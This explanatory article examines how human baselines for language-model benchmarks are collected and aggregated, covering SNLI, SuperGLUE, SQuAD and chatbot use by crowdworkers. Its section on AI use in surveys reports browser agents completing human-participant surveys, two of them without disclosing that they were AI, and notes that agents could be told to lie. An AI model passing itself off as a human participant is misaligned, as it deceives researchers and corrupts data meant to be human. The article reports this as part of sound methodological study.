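# Human baselines as a standard for judging how human-like a language model's understanding is

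## What a human baseline is and what it is used to claim

A human baseline is people's result on a test, which researchers use as a reference for judging a model's result on the same test. Developers and critics of large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce it) use these baselines because a score is hard to interpret on its own. A model that gets 85% on a reading test is behind if people get 95% and ahead if they get 70%. Claims that a model understands language "at human level" or better are usually based on such a comparison.

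In one question from such a test, a caption describes a woman in a tan top and jeans sitting on a bench with headphones on. The sentence below it is "A woman is listening to music." The test-taker labels this second sentence "entailment" if it is definitely true given the caption, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Researchers call this task natural language inference, and call any single question or stimulus in a test an item.

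This item comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Of the five people who labelled the item, three chose entailment and two chose neutral. Bowman and colleagues treated the majority's answer as the single human answer, so entailment became the item's gold label, the answer scored as correct.

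Five years later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, gave the same item to a hundred people, and 93 chose neutral. (Headphones can play a podcast, or nothing at all.) An item's label distribution is the share of people who chose each answer, here 93% neutral, 7% entailment and 0% contradiction.

If a model answered "neutral", its answer would be wrong according to the key, even though nearly everyone in the larger group would agree with it. Whether the model did well depends on which human answers count and what they are used for.

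The headphones item is an extreme case. Nie and colleagues picked SNLI items on which the original five people had split three to two, and the new majority overturned the old label on a quarter of them. Those overturned labels make up less than 4% of the 10,000 items they drew from. On most items the answer key and the crowd agree, so it matters less which human answers are used.

### Four uses of human answers

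The most familiar use of human answers is as a target for models to beat. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) introduced a set of eight English comprehension tasks and reported an estimated human score of 89.8 alongside its own best system's 71.5, so other teams could see how much improvement was needed to match people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts progress by expressing the score of each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% above that baseline.

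Researchers also treat the human score as an estimate of the best possible score. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman did this in *GLUE Human Baseline*, where they measured people on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, to find out which tasks still had room for improvement. When the human score is used this way, a model that beats it shows that the estimate was wrong in some way, whereas beating a target is simply a success. In SNLI, an individual person's label agreed with the gold label 89% of the time. A model that agrees with the gold label 95% of the time may have come closer to the consensus than any one person does, or it may have picked up quirks in the gold labels that have nothing to do with reading.

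A third use of human answers is to set or check a test's answer key. SNLI's gold labels are simply majority votes. For other tests, the designers write the key and people check it. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) gave 21 people a batch of questions about what a pronoun refers to. On a few questions, fewer than half chose the intended answer. Davis and colleagues thought it unreasonable to call those people wrong. They blamed the questions instead, and for the coming contest they kept only problems on which people had largely agreed. On the 60 pronoun problems they kept from books and other existing texts, people's answers matched the key 96.75% of the time, but Davis and colleagues noted that this figure is not statistically sound because they had used people's agreement to select the problems.

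Finally, human answers can be a pattern for the model to match. Here the whole label distribution matters, and a model that puts all its confidence in "neutral" misses the seven people who disagreed. Nie and colleagues compared models with people in this way. *CogGym* (2026), a system for giving cognitive science experiments to language models, includes a prompt in which the model must estimate how a group of human participants would respond, and the researchers compare its estimate with the real responses. People's answers are noisy, so such comparisons need a measure of how consistent they are. One such measure is split-half reliability, which is how well the answers of one random half of the participants match those of the other half. If the halves match poorly, researchers cannot expect a model to match either half well.

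A single dataset often serves several of these uses. SNLI's five labels per item produced both the answer key and the 89% agreement figure that can stand in for a best possible score, and a subset of the items later became a pattern to match. This overlap can cause problems, as it does in SQuAD 1.1, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) reports that SQuAD's makers collected at least three human answers to each question, treated one as the "human prediction" and marked it against the rest, which they took as the truth. The resulting baseline measures how often people select the same words. A reader who understood the paragraph perfectly but selected a slightly longer phrase could lose points, and Tedeschi and colleagues think the procedure probably underrates people.

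### Human-level and human-like

A human baseline can serve as a target score or as a pattern of responses to compare with a model's, and the two uses support different claims. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) call a system human-level if it scores as well as people do, by whatever method. They call it human-like only if it resembles people in which answers it gives, which errors it makes and how uncertain its answers are.

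Much of the evidence about how alike a model and a person are comes from which items each gets wrong. If both got 80% of the items right and their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% of the items and both wrong on 4%, so their results would match on 68%. Error consistency measures how much more often two test-takers err on the same items than their accuracies alone would produce.

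A model can reach human-level accuracy without being human-like, as a result from Nie and colleagues shows. They tested RoBERTa-large, a strong model at the time, on 1,599 contentious items from MultiNLI, a companion to SNLI with more varied texts. The model matched the original key on 67.4% of the items, and a fresh group of people matched it on 66% of a 200-item sample. But the model's probabilities were about as far from the human label distribution as an even three-way guess would be (0.31 against 0.30, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum), while the fresh group came within 0.07. The model's human-level accuracy also depended on the choice of key. When the key was the majority of the hundred new answers to each item, people scored 86% and the model scored 63.5%.

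*Lost in Inference* (2024) found that models from that year, which are much newer than RoBERTa, came closer to the human distribution than chance would, but not nearly as close as people come to one another.

A model can also become less human-like as it improves. Psychologists who study reading want to use language models to estimate what a reader expects next. Their usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word or sentence, so unlikely text has high surprisal. In base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that current models are poor substitutes for human readers because they retain far more text than any person could. For example, an obscure surname that makes a reader pause may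 have low surprisal for the model.

A model could also be human-like without being human-level, most clearly on sentences that people themselves get wrong. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave people and a large family of models comprehension questions about seven difficult sentence structures. Some were garden-path sentences, which lead readers to parse them wrongly at first. People averaged no more than 41.7% on any structure. The models did better overall, with averages from 28.3% to 65.3%. On such a test, a perfect score would count against the claim that a model reads as people do. A model that scored 30% because it misread the sentences in the same way people do would be human-like but below human level. The likeness may also vary by sentence type. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that models make errors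 similar to people's on one type of garden-path sentence and quite different errors on another.

Even if a model matched people in answers, errors and uncertainty, that would not show how it arrives at its answers. Ying and colleagues explain why using David Marr's 1982 proposal that any system that processes information can be described at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers its physical machinery. Two people who multiply 18 by 5 agree at the computational level even if one works in columns and the other halves 18 and multiplies by 10. A pocket calculator also agrees with them at that level, but it uses neither person's method and has different physical machinery. Comparisons of test answers mostly provide evidence about the computational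 level.

SNLI shows how far apart the levels can be. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. The classifier could not have grasped how the two sentences relate, yet it chose the right label about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for blind guessing among three evenly spread labels. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as negations that tended to go with one label. A clue of this kind is a shortcut, a regularity in a test that yields right answers without the ability being tested.

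Today's models are far more capable than that classifier, but *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that they still process language differently from people. It reports that models match humans on several linguistic tasks and exceed them at matching verbs to their subjects. Part of its case is that high scores on natural language inference drop quickly once the items stop resembling the training material.

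Psychologists have long distinguished performance, which is what a test-taker does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. A shortcut raises performance above competence. A tired worker who understands both sentences but clicks the wrong box performs below their competence, so human scores need as much scrutiny as model scores.

### From Turing's judge to SuperGLUE

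The idea of measuring machines against people is older than these tests. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a human judge converse with an unseen partner and try to tell whether it was a person or a computer. This compared machines with people directly, but it gave no score, and a program could do well by bluffing. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that plainly unintelligent programs had won contests modeled on Turing's test.

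In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed an alternative with an answer key, the Winograd schema. In one example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the test-taker says what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wanted the answers to be obvious to a human reader, and at first they assumed that people would score close to 100%. David Bender measured human performance in 2015. Davis and colleagues report that his 403 paid online workers answered 40 questions each and got 92.1% right. Based on that figure and their own results, Davis and colleagues set the threshold for "near human" ability at 90%.

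At the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of pronoun problems. By November 2019, a system had reached 90.1% on the standard collection of 273 Winograd sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create or run the challenge, concluded that success on it was not a proxy for common sense. Simple word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, if a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs repairing, a system can choose the roof because "repair" is associated more with roofs than with trees. Other researchers pointed to lax scoring and to leakage from the training data. Leakage includes contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. The original schemas had been on the web for years.

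Models also passed the human estimates on larger benchmarks, and did so faster. They passed the estimate on GLUE by July 2019, little more than a year after its release. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps between models and humans on SuperGLUE, its harder replacement, to be challenging to close. By June 2023, the top system scored 91.3 against the human 89.8 (Schlangen, 2023, *On General Language Understanding*). Tedeschi and colleagues found that the human entry ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and thirtieth on the leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, the successor to SQuAD 1.1.

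In 2026, language models commonly score above the human baseline. Stanford HAI reports that frontier models meet or exceed it on SuperGLUE and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It also reports that the best model outscores human experts on a hard test of long documents, 57.7% to 53.7%, though the experts were limited to 15 minutes. People still led in June 2026 on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, by 83.7% to 81.9%, but that baseline comes from only nine participants, and later models may well have closed the gap.

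Schlangen infers from SuperGLUE that either machines have achieved general language understanding or the benchmark failed to capture what such understanding is. He judged that most researchers had settled on the second answer. That answer is a complaint about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A comparison can also go wrong in the human data. Five people called the headphones item an entailment and a hundred people did not, a disagreement that involved no model. Whether a score is evidence of understanding therefore depends on the human data, the test and the way researchers compare human and model answers.

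## Recruiting and preparing the people who set the baseline

A human score describes the people who took the test, so researchers have to decide whom those people should represent. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, so they ruled out texts that require special knowledge, such as medical notes and scientific papers. A model that beats their baseline has at best beaten ordinary educated readers. A test about contracts or clinical notes would need a baseline from lawyers or doctors, because ordinary readers would set too low a bar.

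Wang and colleagues took the human baselines for four of the eight tasks from earlier papers. They measured the other four themselves, using crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some crowdworkers never went to college and most graduates never do crowdwork, so the score is a fair estimate for college-educated English speakers only if the two groups read about equally well, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

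Native language raises a similar problem, because researchers often screen for something easier to check, such as a worker's location. For ReCoRD, a borrowed task in which readers fill in a missing name in a statement about a news article, the makers accepted only workers located in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, according to Tedeschi and colleagues. Such a rule lets in residents who learned English late and keeps out native speakers in Dublin or Sydney. MultiRC asks readers to mark each of several possible answers to a question as true or false. Its baseline did come from native speakers, but only four.

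ReCoRD's baseline came from 2,257 crowdworkers. For their own tasks, Wang and colleagues collected five answers to each item and took a majority vote, but they did not say how many workers gave those answers. The same five people could have answered every item, or several hundred could have answered a few each. If there were only five, the baseline depends heavily on who they were.

### Training and qualification

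Wang and colleagues used a two-step procedure modeled on the one used for the GLUE baseline. In the training phase, workers read short instructions, could consult an FAQ page, and practiced on up to 30 items from a separate part of the dataset. After answering each item, they compared their answer with the gold label.

This kind of practice prevents errors from misreading the instructions and teaches people how the answer key distinguishes between labels. A newcomer might reasonably label the headphones item from SNLI either "entailment" or "neutral", and a few dozen corrected examples would show which label the key uses in such cases. A trained baseline therefore measures how well people can learn to apply the key's standards, while an untrained one comes closer to measuring how they read without guidance.

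Only workers who had practiced on at least five items and scored at or above the median of all workers could go on to the test, so the published score comes from roughly the better half of the workers. The cutoff was also relative, and it would have been low if most workers had clicked carelessly. Luck matters too when workers can qualify on so few items. If the median were 90%, a worker who had done five items would need all five right. Someone who gets 80% of such items right in the long run would manage that about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and someone who gets 95% right would fail almost a quarter of the time.

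A fixed threshold can let through workers who are guessing. For RTE, an inference task with two possible labels, crowdworkers had to score at least 65% on 20 practice items. A worker guessing at random would pass about 13% of the time.

### Whether low pay explains low human scores

Wang and colleagues paid an average of $23.75 an hour, an estimate they took from the website TurkerView. In their 2023 audit, Tedeschi and colleagues compared this with how other researchers obtained the remaining human scores. The table below combines their findings with the scores. Its last column gives the best result among the top five systems on the leaderboard at the time, all of which are now outdated.

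| Task | People | Items people answered | Hourly pay | Human score | Best system, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 5 crowdworkers per item | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CommitmentBank (is the writer committed to a claim?) | 5 crowdworkers per item | 100 of 250 | $23.75 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA (the likelier cause or effect) | 5 crowdworkers per item | 100 of 500 | $23.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
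| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 crowdworkers per item | all 146 | $23.75 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 5 crowdworkers per item | 500 of 3,000 | $17.00 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | 4 people, mostly on different items | 300 of 1,400 | not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC (which answers are true?) | 4 native speakers | all 166 | not given | 81.8 | 89.6 |
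| ReCoRD (fill in the missing name) | 2,257 crowdworkers | all 10,000 | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that poor pay lowered some of these scores. They write that pay of $3.60 an hour could be one reason systems outscore people by so much on ReCoRD, and that MultiRC's unknown pay rate might explain what they call an 18.2% human error rate.

The table gives this idea little support. ReCoRD's workers earned less than a sixth as much as BoolQ's and scored higher. Among the tasks with a known pay rate, the systems' lead over people is largest on ReCoRD, at 4.7 points, which fits the idea. But the lead is 3.4 points on BoolQ, one of the best-paid tasks, and people are ahead on COPA and WSC, which paid just as well. Good pay also did not guarantee good scores on the tasks that Wang and colleagues tried out and dropped. On PAWS, which tests whether two similarly worded sentences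 mean the same thing, their human baseline was 84%, while BERT, an early language model, reached 91.9%. They blamed such results on the clarity of their instructions and on the workers' engagement and ability.

MultiRC cannot help settle the matter, since nobody knows what its four annotators earned. Its 81.8 is also an F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers that a reader finds with the share of the reader's picks that are correct, so the remaining 18.2% is not an error rate. For example, a reader who finds 36 correct answers, misses 8 and wrongly picks 8 others has an F1 of 81.8. Those 16 errors would be an error rate of 16% if there were 100 possible answers, but 8% if there were 200.

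Pay may still matter, but a comparison across these tasks cannot isolate its effect. The tasks differ in difficulty and scoring, and ReCoRD's workers got guidelines but not the training phase that BoolQ's workers went through. Researchers would have to assign workers at random to different pay rates and give them the same training and items. Tedeschi and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and they worded their suggestion cautiously. Their audit does establish that SuperGLUE's overall human score of 89.8 averages results from people recruited, trained and paid in very different ways.

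### Attention checks and the choice of items

Some participants stop reading partway through, so researchers try to catch them with attention checks, which are easy questions that anyone who reads them will get right. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human baselines for questions about images and kept only participants who failed at most two of eight attention checks. Of the 100 people in their main online study, 84 passed all eight.

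Researchers should base an exclusion rule like this on questions outside the test and set it before anyone sees the results. If they drop people for doing badly on the test itself, the human score rises automatically. SuperGLUE's median rule has a milder version of this effect because the practice items closely resemble the test items.

Researchers must also choose which items people see. Human answers cost more than model answers, so people usually get only a sample. On BoolQ, people answered 3% of the test set, while models answered all of it. Wang and colleagues drew those 100 items at random, so the sample favors neither side on average, although Tedeschi and colleagues regard such comparisons as unfair. The main problem with so small a sample is imprecision. An accuracy of 89% on 100 items has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so the best 2023 system's score of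 92.4 is well within the range of plausible human scores. Even the perfect human score on COPA, 100 out of 100, is compatible with a long-run accuracy of about 97%.

Wang and colleagues wanted a benchmark with room for improvement, so they excluded tasks on which BERT beat, matched or came close to their crowdworkers. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means that people's lead over machines at SuperGLUE's launch was partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. The selection removed tasks on which unclear instructions had lowered the human score, and was more likely to keep tasks on which bad luck had lowered the model's score.

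### Three speakers per language

Newer benchmarks do not necessarily have more reliable baselines. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 35,927 items in English, Chinese and Korean. Most of it concerns the form of text rather than its meaning, with tasks such as counting letters, sorting sentences by length, or reordering words so that no two adjacent words stay adjacent. For the human baseline, Zhao and colleagues recruited three native speakers of each language, all university-educated adults and none a specialist in linguistics or computer science. They drew 200 questions for each of the ten task types.

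People averaged 89.2%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6%. Stronger models have since replaced o3, so this gap is out of date. On riddles about the structure of words, such as crossword-style clues, o3 scored 52.2% and people scored 46.3%, so human performance was not the upper bound that Zhao and colleagues describe.

Zhao and colleagues defended the small sample with statistical tests that found no significant differences between accuracy on 200 items and accuracy on the full set. This evidence is limited because a test can miss a difference that exists. More importantly, the tests concern whether 200 items can represent a thousand, so they have no bearing on whether three people can represent all speakers of Korean. If individual speakers' accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of three speakers would typically be off by about 6 points (10/√3), no matter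 how many items each answered.

This hardly matters for a gap of more than 20 points, but on the riddles, where the gap is 6 points, choosing three different people might have reversed the result.

### What papers leave out

Readers can make this kind of calculation for TASE because Zhao and colleagues reported how many people took part, which many researchers do not. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. The remaining 21 reported both. Only one paper mentioned a time limit for its participants. Kang and colleagues point out that an undocumented study may still have been careful, but readers can't tell from the paper.

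Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found similar gaps in research on long-form text generation, where people usually judge the quality of a model's writing instead of taking a test themselves. They checked 284 papers by hand against 20 criteria and gave credit for any information, however thin. Even so, only around half of the papers included the guidelines the human judges had followed. Hardly any of the research teams had calculated in advance how large a sample they needed, and few gave a measure of statistical confidence.

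Neither audit covers reading comprehension, so the percentages may not apply to it. Tedeschi and colleagues' audit of SuperGLUE is much smaller but does cover reading comprehension, and they noticed that the same information was missing: the number of annotators, their backgrounds, and the instructions they received.

### Crowdworkers who answer with a language model

SuperGLUE's workers answered its questions in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. Anyone collecting a baseline today has to consider that some participants will use a chatbot to answer. The "human" score then partly measures a language model, and if human and model error patterns look similar, that could be because both came from language models.

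Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first measurement around the beginning of June 2023. They paid 44 MTurk workers a dollar each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, and obtained 46 distinct summaries. General-purpose detectors did poorly on such summaries. GPTZero, for example, identified only six of ten that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT.

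Veselovsky and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier on summaries of the same abstracts, 128 written by people for an earlier study and 320 by ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test summaries correctly, and 97% when its training data included no summaries of the abstracts being tested. Of the 46 summaries they were checking, the classifier gave 21 (46%) a probability above 50% of being artificial, and 15 (33%) a probability of at least 98%.

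As a check, they had recorded the workers' keystrokes. The classifier labeled all five summaries that involved no pasting as human, which is reassuring, but five is far too few to establish how often it mistakes human writing for a chatbot's. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarizing because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. That made it an unusually tempting task to hand to one, so the result does not transfer directly to a test in which people click on one of three labels.

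When cheating is rare, even a very accurate detector can flag many honest people. Suppose 8% of participants use a chatbot, and a detector correctly classifies 97% of chatbot users and 97% of honest participants. Out of 1,000 participants, it would flag about 78 of the 80 chatbot users and about 28 honest people, so more than a quarter of the people flagged would be honest.

#### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

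The 8% in that example comes from Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). In July and August 2025, they gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy that resembled ordinary academic research, with open-ended questions, attention checks and a multiple-choice comprehension question about a short explanatory passage. They recruited on both MTurk and Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, with the same approval-rate requirement and pay of about $15 an hour on each.

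Xu and Malkin treated copying and pasting as the main signs of AI use. They flagged participants who copied survey text and then pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open-ended answer, or who admitted to using AI. This flagged four of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on MTurk. These are suspected cases, because Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used a chatbot. Pay was the same on both platforms, so it cannot explain the difference. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together or were the same person.

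The other signs they tried were less dependable:

- **Human judgment.** Two raters read the answers and passed as human 11 of the participants whom the copy-and-paste rule or an admission had flagged. They suspected six others whom it had not.
- **Leaving the page.** Frequent switching to another browser tab classified about 80% of participants in line with the main signs, but it both missed many suspects and flagged many people who were not suspects.
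- **Speed.** Suspected AI users were no faster than the others. Their median time was in fact longer, at about 10 minutes against 6, although the difference was not statistically significant.
- **Odd questions.** Asked for the shape of a red ball, about 80% of suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle".

The finding on speed conflicts with common practice. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, and 28 of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. Fast completion may reveal people who are not trying, but it is a poor guide to who is using a chatbot. About 57% of the 44 excluded suspect answers, while 14% kept them without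 any special treatment. Researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond to the survey, so the true share who have noticed AI-written answers may be lower than 44%.

#### The effect on a comprehension score

Xu and Malkin found that only 67.4% of suspected AI users answered the comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the other participants, even though all the chatbots they tested got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, so the lower accuracy may reflect the platform more than the use of AI.

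It is therefore hard to predict whether a contaminated baseline will be too high or too low. Participants who click carelessly lower the human score, which makes models look better by comparison, while those who pass each question to a chatbot move the human score toward the model's. Chatbot use would be especially hard to detect on a comprehension test, because a participant can photograph the screen and click an answer without pasting anything. None of these studies measured how common that is.

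Precautions against participants using AI help only somewhat. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none, a difference that could be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave answers that were irrelevant or nearly empty.

AI agents that operate a web browser can now complete a survey without human involvement. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tried three of them, 90 times each. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. The Claude and Perplexity agents finished 63 surveys between them and disclosed that they were AI in 61. This disclosure is useful for now, but it depends on the agent's developer and on the user, who could instruct the agent to lie. For studies that need authentic human answers, Velutharambath and colleagues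 suggest considering laboratory sessions or supervised online ones. Supervision would make a baseline more trustworthy but would cost more per person, which pushes researchers back toward very small groups like the one behind TASE.

### What a report of a human baseline must state

Several of the works above include recommendations on reporting. There is also a formal standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), under which developers must describe the people behind any human baseline or explain why they have none. Adapted to tests of understanding, these recommendations come to the following list:

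- the population that the baseline represents, and the participants' actual education, expertise and native language
- where and when the researchers recruited them, and what they paid
- how many people took part in total, and how many answered each item
- the instructions and training, the qualification test, and how many people it turned away
- which items people answered, how the researchers chose them, and whether models answered the same ones
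- time limits, permitted aids, and any other differences from the conditions for models
- the rules for excluding participants, including any checks for AI use, with the score before and after exclusions
- the method for combining answers into one score, along with each participant's individual answers

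## Turning many people's answers into one human score

One set of human answers can yield several human scores. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test in which people and models pick the most likely of four continuations of a scene. Five crowdworkers answered 100 of its questions and averaged 82.8% individually. A majority vote of three workers scored about 85%, and a vote of all five scored 88%. The paper's first author, who answered as an expert, scored 85%.

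Two months later, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, reported that their model scored 86.3% on the full test. It beat the average worker, the three-person vote and the expert, but lost to the five-person vote. BERT is long obsolete, but anyone who reports a human baseline still has to choose among such figures. There are four common ones:

| Human score | How researchers compute it | Question it answers |
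|---|---|---|
| Average individual | Mark each person against the key, then average the marks | How well does a typical member of this group do? |
| Majority vote | Take the most common answer to each item, then mark those answers | How well does the group do when it pools its answers? |
| Best individual | Take the highest mark that anyone got | How well can a person do? |
| One against the others | Use other people's answers as the key and mark one person against them | How closely do people agree with one another? |

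SuperGLUE's overall human score mixes two of these methods. Tedeschi and colleagues note that most of its tasks use majority votes, while the 80% on WiC, the word-sense task, is the average of individual scores that ranged from 79% to 82%.

The best individual's score is partly luck. If five people each have a long-run accuracy of 80% and answer 100 items, the top scorer will typically get about 85 right. Researchers can avoid this inflation by picking the best person on one half of the items and reporting that person's score on the other half.

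*To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (2024) estimates expert performance on a text-marking task by choosing the best annotator separately for each text. This can produce a score far above what any real person achieves. On a right-or-wrong test, for example, five independent people with 80% accuracy would score 99.97% this way, because at least one of them is nearly always right.

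### What a majority vote does to errors

Suppose five people answer a yes/no item, each is right with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent. The vote is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

If five people answer independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. Voting adds 14 points to the score although nobody has read any better. It lowers the score on items that most people get wrong. If each person is right 45% of the time, the vote is right only 40.7% of the time.

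Larger panels strengthen both effects. If eleven independent people are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote will be right almost 99% of the time. A majority-vote score therefore means little without the number of voters. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), panels sorted research pitches into four quality tiers. After filtering, the junior panel's vote was right 40.8% of the time and the experts' vote 39.7%. But the junior panel was larger, and when the researchers reduced it to the size of the expert panel, its average accuracy fell to 36.1%.

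#### When people make the same mistakes

Real errors are rarely independent, because some items are harder than others. Suppose each person gets 95% right on 70 easy items and 45% right on 30 items with a misleading phrase. Everyone still averages 80%. The vote is almost perfect on the easy items but gets only 40.7% of the misleading ones right, for a total of 82.1%, so it gains about 2 points instead of 14.

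The SWAG workers show this pattern. Individually, they were right 82.8% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a vote among five of them should be right at least 96% of the time, but it was right 88% of the time.

Majority voting helped even less in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018). The paper introduced CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists had labeled as acceptable or unacceptable English. Five linguistics PhD students judged 200 of the sentences and agreed with the labels 86.1% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have matched the labels about 98% of the time. It matched 87% of the time according to the paper's text, or 89% according to its results table.

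The students agreed with their own majority 93% of the time, more often than they agreed with the answer key. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of the mismatch with the key to scanning errors in the source texts, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect. Voting can't remove this kind of disagreement, because it corrects individual slips but keeps whatever the voters have in common, including a misreading or an objection to a bad key.

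A majority vote can also score 100% because of how the test sentences were selected. *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart to CoLA, collected judgments on 1,751 sentences from sources outside its training material and deleted the 380 on which the majority contradicted the answer key. This raised the majority's agreement with the key from about 78% to 100%.

### One person marked against the others: SQuAD

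Voting is awkward when people don't choose from fixed options, as in SQuAD, where they highlight a phrase in a paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) therefore took the second person's answer to each question as the human prediction and scored it against the other people's answers.

The two measures used were exact match and F1. Exact match gives credit only for the same phrase, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If one reader highlights "monsoon trough" and the key has "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact match is 0. All of the reader's words are in the key's phrase, but they make up only two of its four words, not counting "the", so the F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%.

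People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on the SQuAD reading comprehension dataset. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the mismatches came mostly from answers that included or left out inessential words. The 77% therefore does not mean that people misunderstood almost a quarter of the questions.

Using only the second answer also makes the score depend on who happened to give it. *FQuAD* (2020), a French version of the test, treats each of three answers in turn as the prediction and averages the scores.

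#### The extra answer in the model's key

*MeeQA* (2023) identifies another problem with FQuAD's rotation. A model's answer counts as right if it matches any of the human answers, while a person's answer can match only the other people's answers. With three human answers per question, the model has three chances to match and the person has two.

Suppose two people highlight "monsoon trough" and a third highlights the longer phrase. The third person matches neither of the others and gets no credit for an exact match. A model that highlights the same longer phrase gets full credit, because the third person's answer is now part of the key. MeeQA corrects for this by marking the model against every possible pair of the three answers and averaging the results. The longer phrase is in two of the three pairs, so the model gets two-thirds of a point. The number of answers in the key also affects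 F1. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) reports that F1 underrates models' answers but comes closer to people's judgments of correctness as the key includes more answers.

This advantage bears on an early claim of superhuman reading. On SQuAD 1.1, Devlin and colleagues list an F1 of 91.2 for people, 91.8 for a single BERT system and 93.2 for seven BERT systems combined. The combined systems benefited from pooling, while the human score came from one person's answer to each question. The single system led by only 0.6 points, which the extra answer in the key used to score it might account for. By 2020 the best system had reached 95.4, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), and the extra answer is unlikely to account for all of that larger gap.

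In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) switched to a majority vote to compute the human score for SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the paragraph cannot answer. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and broke ties in favor of answering, then in favor of the shorter phrase. They thought the old single-person method probably underestimated people. Models passed the new human score in March 2019, ten months after the first results.

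### The GLUE baseline

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, applied one procedure to all nine GLUE tasks. Crowdworkers read brief instructions and practiced on 20 items, with the 65% pass mark already described for RTE. Nangia and Bowman then drew 500 test items per task, or 145 for one small task, and collected five workers' answers to each. They took a majority vote, except on a task with numerical ratings, where they averaged the ratings.

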